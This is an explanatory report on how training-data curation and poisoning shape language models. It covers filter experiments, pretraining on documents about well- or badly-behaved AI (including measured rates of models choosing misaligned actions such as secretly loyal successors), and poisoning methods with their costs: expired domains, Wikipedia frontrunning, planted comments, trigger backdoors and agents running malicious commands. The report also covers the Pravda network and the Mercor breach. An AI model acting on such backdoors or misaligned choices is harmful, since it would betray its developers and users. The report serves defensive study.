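*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether presentation alone can change a document's score. The study used 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, the web dataset from which Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu. A language model rewrote each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two other classifiers showed larger increases. The average rose in all 26 subject areas. At a threshold of 3, the rewriting would have let in roughly 6% or 7% (the paper gives both figures) of documents that FineWeb-Edu's filter would otherwise have rejected.

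Some of this increase may be deserved, since a well-organised page can be easier to learn from than a messy one with the same facts. But evidence also suggests that Llama 3's original grades were too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 documents by the same instructions, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for typical pages could be smaller. Either way, website owners can cheaply improve their chances of getting into a training set by rewriting their pages.

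### What happens to the model: quality, toxicity and age

To find out how a filter changes what a model learns, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data, because knowing which pages the filter removes isn't enough to predict the effect. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They then fine-tuned the models on the same tasks, so any systematic difference in the results had to come from pretraining.

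They tested a quality filter from Google and a toxicity filter, which scores how likely readers are to find a text profane, insulting, explicit or threatening. They also reversed each filter, removing the pages it would normally be most likely to keep. The table shows the effect on question answering for models pretrained on C4, compared with a model pretrained on the whole dataset.

| Pages removed from C4 | Share of data left | Change in average score |
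|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

The quality filter improved the average score even after it had removed more than half of the data, but under the strict filter, performance on questions about books fell by 6.7%. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce abuse, but also worse at recognising it and at answering ordinary questions. Some of this loss may come from having less text, though the models with quality filters also had less text and still improved.

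Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering increased the amount of toxic text that models produced, because high-quality text can also be toxic. Books, for example, contain well-edited prose along with strong language and erotic scenes. Curators should therefore choose different data for a polite model than for one that moderates content well, and they cannot rely on a general quality score for either.

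The choice of sources had effects that a curator might not expect. Removing the academic papers from the Pile slightly improved the average score on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. The researchers suggest that general web text already covers many academic subjects. Books made up only about 7% of the data, but removing them lowered the average across all subjects by 2.7%.

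Longpre and colleagues trained four models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right period. A year's mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered them by more, about 2.8 points. Pretraining data could be too new as well as too old. The 2019 model's data predates COVID, but the 2022 model also did worse than older models on tasks from the Obama years. In a much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, the age of the pretraining data had almost no effect on average, so it may matter more in larger models.

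These controlled experiments are good evidence that curation causes the differences. But we can't infer from them how large the differences would be in a current commercial model, which is far bigger and goes through much more training after the first stage.

### Documents about AI, and documents about dangerous biology

Curators can also try to change how a model behaves. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a chatbot might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens.

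They trained four versions of the model. The first used ordinary web data. The second used the same data without documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The systems behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

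The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The misalignment score is how often the model picks the action that goes against the developers' intentions. Language models wrote the synthetic documents to match one group of scenarios, which came from articles. None of the documents matched the other group, which came from textbooks.

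| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered data rarely showed an AI facing a difficult choice, while the added documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. The textbook results show that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad examples had a small effect, but none on the textbook questions.

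A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% in the first row isn't evidence of a strong tendency to misbehave. Choosing the right answer from two is also easier than acting well during a long task, and the researchers note that their models were too limited for more realistic tests. They trained each version only once because of the cost. The added documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general.

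Removing documents makes more sense when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this approach to dangerous biology in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can teach these models to refuse questions about pathogens, but a user can remove the refusals with further training. If the model never learned the material, the user has to supply it. Tice and colleagues, whose baseline model comes from the same project, cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that strict filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical subject. A user can still get around the filtering by pasting the missing information into the conversation or connecting the model to a search engine.

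### Do models share the politics of their data?

The evidence on politics is correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six training sets used for three families of open models and used language models to classify them. Only about 5% of the documents in the pretraining sets leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by factors ranging from 1.7 to 6.3.

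For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, the researchers gave each dataset a stance score:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

Here S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 75 support it and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collected 2,160 answers to each, with different wordings and repeated attempts.

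The stances of models and data correlated closely, at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the base version of Olmo 3, the correlation with midtraining data was 0.91. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant because many of its answers were unusable.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, partly because each correlation rests on only eight issues. The four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances, so a model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model's politics by a corresponding amount. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on data with different political content, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about AI.

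Different teams built the datasets with different filters, yet they all leaned the same way on every issue. The filters seem to have affected only the strength of some stances, notably on economic and foreign policy. This suggests that curators don't control everything a model learns. A team that changes its punctuation rules or its threshold for educational value is still choosing from much the same English-language web, and the politics of that web mostly remain after filtering. The comparison doesn't show what effect a curator could have by selecting documents for their political position.

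### How much survives later training?

Experiments so far suggest that fine-tuning reduces some effects of pretraining data without removing them, so the choice of web pages still matters. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning on recent examples didn't fully make up for old pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same fine-tuning and preference tuning, including safety examples, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. But the model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one with ordinary data, possibly because a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it. A curator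 therefore can't assume that a harmful document in pretraining will produce a harmful chatbot.

The timing of the data also matters. When the researchers added the good examples only at the end of pretraining, they needed about a tenth as much synthetic text. After fine-tuning and preference tuning, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received the examples throughout. Someone who controls a small amount of data late in pretraining may therefore have nearly as much influence as someone who controls a much larger amount spread over the whole run.

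The Olmo 3 models that Ceron and colleagues examined already had a political leaning after pretraining, and its direction did not change afterwards. The fine-tuning data contained fewer political documents, but these leaned further left and took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. It is therefore hard to say how much each stage contributed to the finished models' politics. Neither study tested the long periods of reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now use, which could further weaken the influence of pretraining.

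### Do safety filters help censors?

A filter that removes instructions for making a weapon could remove accounts of a massacre if somebody gave it different examples. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally improving the tools of censorship. Their argument covers every stage of training and use, but they think filtering pretraining data has the deepest effect, because a model can't normally reproduce information it never saw unless someone supplies it later. Filtering is also the hardest method to misuse, since it requires access to the whole training process and enough money to retrain a model.

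They recognise that people disagree about where harmful speech begins, so they define misuse narrowly. It must either violate internationally recognised human rights or serve the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

Ball and Hackemann's main example is China, where, according to a 2024 *Financial Times* report they cite, companies removed "problematic" information from training data and compiled lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" to show what party leaders consider safe for training. Studies have found that Western models also leave out politically sensitive information when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the censored text available in that language. Western companies can therefore reproduce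 a government's censorship without intending to.

Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They point to suicides linked to chatbots, the help that criminals could get from unrestricted models, and the greater harm that more autonomous systems might do. They also discuss the libertarian argument that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. Other critics may think the warning is exaggerated, because governments can ban foreign models, and courts and laws in democracies limit what governments and companies can do. Ball and Hackemann reply that many countries lack such laws, and that American free-speech law might protect a company that slants its own model.

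The filtering technique is neutral, but it is less clear how much safety research adds to it. OpenAI and Hugging Face built their quality filters to improve test scores, and a censor could use the same method with different reference texts. Keyword lists are even older. Censors would keep most of what they need if all research on safety filters stopped. More worrying, language models are getting better at recognising a viewpoint in text that contains none of a censor's keywords, and developers who only want better data have good reason to continue that work.

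The case for filtering also depends on its purpose. Experiments support removing low-quality text and withholding specialised knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. There is less support for removing everything offensive, which made models worse at recognising abuse. Removing all discussion of AI worked less well than adding good examples. A narrow filter is also easier to defend against charges of censorship, because outsiders can compare its stated purpose with the documents it removed.

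That comparison requires access to the rules and the rejected documents. If a model can't describe a historical event, the relevant pages may have failed a political test, contained a word on an obscenity list or scored 2 for educational value, and no one can tell which from the model's answers. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors. For developers beyond the reach of disclosure rules, including those who work with a censoring government, they propose standard tests that anyone can run from outside. Those tests could show that information is missing, but not who removed it.

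## What can someone do who can alter a training source?

Someone may be able to add documents to a training set just by publishing them on a website, whereas removing documents requires access to the pipeline that builds the set. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A poisoner may want to make a model worse at everything, or to make it repeat a false claim to anyone who asks. A backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger, is harder to notice because a developer who tests the model without the trigger gets ordinary answers.

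Poisoning works through ordinary training and doesn't require a flaw in the software. If a rare phrase always comes before gibberish in the training data, the model can lower its loss by learning to produce gibberish after that phrase. Hardly any clean documents contain the phrase, so they do little to correct the behavior.

### Changes between the check and the copy

An attacker first has to get the material into the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to do this that depended on timing. They also warned the maintainers of the affected datasets.

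Many image datasets are lists of links and captions, so each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was made. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. The developer then downloads pictures the curator never saw. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60 a year.

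The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each one, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

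To defend against substitution, the curator can publish the SHA-256 hash of each picture next to its address, and the download program can discard any picture that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely if the curator computed the hash before the attack and the list itself is safe. Computing hashes takes little time, but the check can discard a lot of data. When Carlini and colleagues rechecked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving pictures, presumably mostly because websites had resized or recompressed them. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a malicious picture that passes. The maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes after the warning.

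The other attack, frontrunning, exploits scheduled snapshots. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that gets into a copy stays there after volunteers correct the live article. Because the copying followed a predictable order, an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without editing anything, that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They acknowledge that edit limits and bans would stop an attacker well before that point, but an attacker needs far fewer articles.

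Hashes are useless here, because the vandalised article is exactly what the snapshot contains. The defence is to make the attacker keep the bad edit in place for longer. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, the share of articles protected from a randomly timed edit would be about

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

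Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. That would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait, but the data would be slightly older and the process would take some extra work. An attacker could still pick an article that few people watch, or make a change too subtle for editors to notice. A day's delay also doesn't help with lists of images, since a domain can change hands years after the curator's check.

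### Text that is malicious from the start

These defences work only if a good version once existed. Common Crawl has no such version to compare with, because a page may have been malicious when the crawler first visited it. The attacker doesn't have to own the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on someone else's website would survive into a training set.

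The team examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them. It then replaced real comments with planted ones in its own copies, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

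$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

By this estimate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. The real number could be higher, because the first factor counts every page with detected comments, and some of those sites have moderators or require an account. Still, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's data (0.067%).

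Graf and colleagues also tried advertisements, which let outsiders place text on many sites at once, but these failed because the crawler didn't save the advertising text. Some developers have a language model rewrite documents to improve their data. This removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. A curator who relies on rewriting may therefore remove the crudest attacks while making the surviving false claims read better.

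### How many documents does a backdoor need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of a poisoning attack should be measured by the number of poisoned samples rather than by their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure the percentage, and often assumed it was 0.1%.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest models were therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

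To measure the effect, the researchers used perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss per token, L:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20. Random text has a very high perplexity because it is hard to predict. The researchers compared the perplexity of the text that each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

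Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German, by resuming the training of a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

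The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team taught a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. This matters for data vendors, whose contractors write examples for this stage. Souly and colleagues note, however, that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce.

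Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers continued for at least 1,700 steps and found that how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. The result suggests that poisoning is not necessarily permanent, but a developer can't assume that more clean data will remove a backdoor by a given time.

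### Why a constant number is worse than a constant percentage

If an attacker needed to alter a fixed percentage of the training data, large models would be safer because they train on more text. The table shows how many documents of the length used by Souly and colleagues would make up 0.1% of training sets of different sizes.

| Training set | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed if the number is constant |
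|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 250 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | About 3.5 million | 250, if the pattern continues |

One person could write 250 documents, while few people could place 3.5 million without attracting attention. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, so an attacker has more places to put the documents.

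Inspection is also less useful if an attack needs only a constant number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final Olmo 3 mixture. If 250 of them were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.08% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker could get about 250 poisoned documents past a filter that catches 99% of them by submitting 25,000.

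The last row of the table is an extrapolation, and possibly a large one. Souly and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters. They placed the poison directly in the training data, so it didn't have to survive a crawler or a quality filter. They also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection and concludes that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Newspapers and policy papers often repeat the 250-document figure without these conditions.

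### What the experiments of 2026 add

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made command-line agents run a malicious command. These agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The team pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put them through the later stages of training (fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning) with clean data only. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or ordinary text that might appear in a user's request. An attack on a prompt counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

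| Model size | Success with ordinary text as trigger | Success with rare symbols as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived clean training and was stronger in larger models. Tests of general ability did not reveal it, because the poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones after pretraining. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

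These results extend Souly and colleagues' work more than they replicate it. The 0.1% dose came to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, using the rare symbols and the largest model, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts. A dose in between did slightly worse, at 0.8%, probably because results from one model per dose are noisy. A success rate of 1.4% could still be serious for software with millions of users. But 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed, so an attacker may need many more documents to plant a harmful action that survives the whole training process than to make a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so they didn't test whether the required number stays constant as clean data grows. They also leave open whether an attacker could plant something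 more flexible than a fixed command, such as a habit of writing subtle security flaws.

Graf and colleagues got the opposite result, so larger models are not always more vulnerable. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. The two studies may not conflict. A preference between two companies has no special trigger, so ordinary conversations may weaken it, while clean examples rarely affect a specific reaction to a specific phrase.

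Damage to a model's general quality seems to follow a different rule again. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training data and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fitted

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned documents. If the model responded smoothly to poison, the exponent a would normally be 2, because a small shift from the best parameter setting raises the loss by roughly the square of the shift. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers. They explain this by noting that some valuable information appears only in rare, extreme examples. A learner loses this information if it limits the influence of such examples, but lets in more poison otherwise.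 In their theory, this pushes a below 2, which makes small doses more harmful than in the smooth case. At a dose of 1%, for example, an exponent of 1.5 gives ten times the damage of an exponent of 2 if C is the same. Both C and a changed with model size and training length, so a dose that did little harm to one model isn't necessarily safe for another.

### False medical claims

An attacker may not need a backdoor to cause harm. If a model gives everyone false information about a drug, without any trigger, it could harm a patient who asks about that drug.

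According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, some clinical models learn from published biomedical articles and others from patient records with the names removed. An outsider might influence the first kind by publishing an article. Poisoning the second kind would normally require write access to hospital data. Because training is expensive, clinical researchers tend to share finished models and adapt them to jobs such as summarising notes. One poisoned model could therefore reach hospitals whose own records nobody had altered.

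One of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted favoured one vaccine maker, Pfizer or Moderna, over the other. They wrote 60 prompts with answers that favoured the chosen company for various reasons, put 40 in the training data and used the other 20 as a test. The models became more likely to favour the attacker's preferred company in this pair, as well as in a pair of carmakers and a pair of aircraft makers. The researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared answers and didn't assess harm to patients, so the result doesn't show that a model would give dangerous medical advice. But the planted text didn't need to look strange, because a false claim about a vaccine can be fluent, polite and free of spam.

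General quality filters are poorly suited to finding such text. The GPT-3-type filter that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored reliable news outlets no higher than unreliable ones. Curators of medical data have to compare the text's claims with a trusted medical reference, which takes much more work than scoring style and works only for questions on which the reference is complete and up to date. Cleaning the training data also can't stop every attack on a medical model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers both altered fine-tuning data and malicious instructions in the prompt, and a record of training sources would not help against malicious prompts.

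### Is the Pravda network influencing chatbots?

The best-known suspected case of real-world poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people seem to read the sites. One gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder.

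The American Sunlight Project suspected that the material was meant for crawlers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested the effect in March 2025 by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, reports that about one in three responses repeated the false claims. heise online's *Poisoning training data* adds that NewsGuard has faced criticism. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was already promoting, so a third is not the error rate for ordinary questions about Russia or Ukraine. The answers also don't show how the claims reached the chatbots.

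A claim can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. In training, text changes the model's parameters, and the model may repeat the claim even when it is offline. In live search, the chatbot finds a page after the user asks a question and adds it to its input, while the parameters stay the same. A company can deal with the second problem by blocking the website from its search results, but this doesn't undo the effect of text already used in training.

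Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in a small study titled *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They instead attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published very little. If only a propaganda site has written about an invented scandal in a small town, a search will return that site. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) similarly asked whether the affair was a moral panic.

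The two explanations are compatible, however, because a propagandist can look for a data void and fill it on purpose. Maristany de las Casas (2025) raises this possibility in *Talking points*. Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe websites until AI systems find and summarise them. So Alyukov and colleagues explain well why the propaganda appears in answers, but their explanation doesn't settle what the publishers intended.

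*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, provides better evidence about training. It reports that Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. By comparison, each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion items. The Pravda site helps crawlers by giving them a directory of its articles.

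DFRLab also tested whether models had learned propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model would write the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article about Ukrainian "biolabs" from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But the method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, without their text, because the text loaded through a script that the crawler didn't run.

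DFRLab couldn't test most Pravda articles because they are newer than the model's training data, which end in December 2023. Its statement that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore a prediction. If the pages survived filtering at Olmo 3's average rate of about one in eighty, some 500 would remain. That is more than the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments, but those all taught the same association, while Pravda's articles cover thousands of subjects that other sources also cover extensively. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence also may not endorse the article when a user asks a question.

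There is good evidence that Russian propaganda has reached chatbots' answers and that Pravda's pages are in an archive used for training. Nobody has yet shown that those pages changed the answers a model gives when it can't search the web. To test this, a developer would have to train matching models with and without the pages, or at least compare a recent open model's offline answers on topics Pravda covered with its answers on topics Pravda didn't cover.

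### What a defender needs to know about each item

A developer who finds one poisoned document has to find the others, which may have nothing in common except their source. Suppose she finds a dangerous claim about a bee medicine on the beekeeping club's page. She needs the exact text the crawler saved, with its hash and the time of collection. She also needs the date the domain last changed owners, because someone may have bought it after the curator approved the page.

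Then she has to find out who wrote the claim. If a stranger wrote it in a comment on the club's website, a record that names only the website would lead her to blame the club and delete its harmless pages, while missing the same stranger's comments on 200 other sites. A useful record would separate the comment from the article and keep the commenter's account name, if the site shows one. A determined attacker can use many accounts, and even a signed record shows only who vouched for the text, not whether it is true. But an investigator can still search for shared accounts, owners and posting times when the wording is no help.

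Finally, the developer needs to know which training runs used the document, at what stage and how many times. Deleting the file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. With a list of the models those runs produced, and of any later models trained on their output, she can decide which to test, retrain or withdraw.

She will probably miss some poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on the finished agent, such as running it in an isolated environment, limiting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky commands. These controls work regardless of the trigger, because the agent has to run a command to do harm. They offer less protection against a chatbot that gives false medical advice, because the harm comes from the answer itself.

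## What can leak through the people and firms that handle training data?

Leaking training data requires only read access, which far more people have than the write access needed to poison it. A contractor who can't change any filter settings may still see the questions a laboratory is paying for and the instructions for answering them. Software that handles the files can also read them.

### What can a reader learn?

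Leaks can expose personal data about the people described in the training data, such as patients or the customers in an old email archive. They can also expose the people who made the training data, because a data vendor may hold its contractors' identity documents, bank details and interview recordings.

The examples themselves are worth stealing because they are expensive to write and easy to copy. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation published in November 2026, describes how vendors buy companies' code repositories, which contain bugs and the engineers' fixes. A developer can then give its model the code from before a fix and test whether the model finds the fix, so anyone who obtains the fixes has the answers to the test.

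A reader can also work out a laboratory's training methods. In ChinaTalk's example, a developer that wants better slide presentations orders a working imitation of PowerPoint to train its model in, and a list of marking criteria (a rubric) that experts help write. The rubric shows what the developer rewards, so a competitor could copy that part of the training without seeing the model.

Orders for training data also reveal a laboratory's plans. Suppose a laboratory commissions 2,000 questions about bee diseases, and the rubric deducts most of the marks for naming a medicine that doesn't exist. A contractor who sees only her own ten questions can guess that the laboratory is working on veterinary advice and that its current model makes up names of medicines.

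American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive data product, according to ChinaTalk. Exclusivity stops the vendor from selling the same files again, but its staff still remember which rubrics failed and can avoid those mistakes for the next client. Laboratories may also worry about who owns a vendor. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave the vendor Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because rival laboratories feared that their technical plans would leak.

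### The breach at Mercor

The 2026 breach at Mercor, a vendor that supplies experts to several leading laboratories, started in third-party software. Fortune (2026) reported that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool with millions of downloads that connects applications to AI services. Such code runs on users' own machines with whatever access the tool has there, so attackers don't need to break into each company separately.

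On 30 March another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data, including candidate profiles, video interviews and source code. Kannegieter repeats this claim in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* and gives an alleged price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. He also writes that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer at the alleged price would have paid less than one day's wages for the work in the files. Both the volume and the price are unconfirmed.

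Mercor confirmed at the end of March that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. The news site TechCrunch examined a sample of the allegedly stolen material. According to Futurism, the sample referred to Slack data and included videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The sample makes it more likely that the hackers had internal files, but it doesn't establish how many, and hackers have a reason to show their best material.

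Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the files would reveal how it trains its models. OpenAI was also reconsidering its work with Mercor, according to Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, the Croatian edition of an April article. By July, The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach.

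Contractors sued Mercor, alleging that its negligence exposed their Social Security numbers and other personal details. Futurism counted five lawsuits, Forbes counted at least six, and Kommersant, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported at least seven class actions in two weeks. Mercor called the accusations speculative and promised to refute them in court.

Coverage since then has established more about the damage to Mercor's business than about what the thieves took. About a week after the hackers' claim, Kannegieter wrote that it was unclear how much of the material was training data or laboratories' secrets and how much was information about the experts. Leaked rubrics would mainly hurt Mercor's clients, while leaked identity documents would mainly hurt its contractors, who can't replace a Social Security number as easily as a laboratory can replace a test.

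### Contractors under stolen names

Someone can also gain read access to training data by getting a job at a firm that handles it. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reported that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks, starting as early as November 2024. Some of the suspects allegedly worked on projects for American laboratories, including Anthropic.

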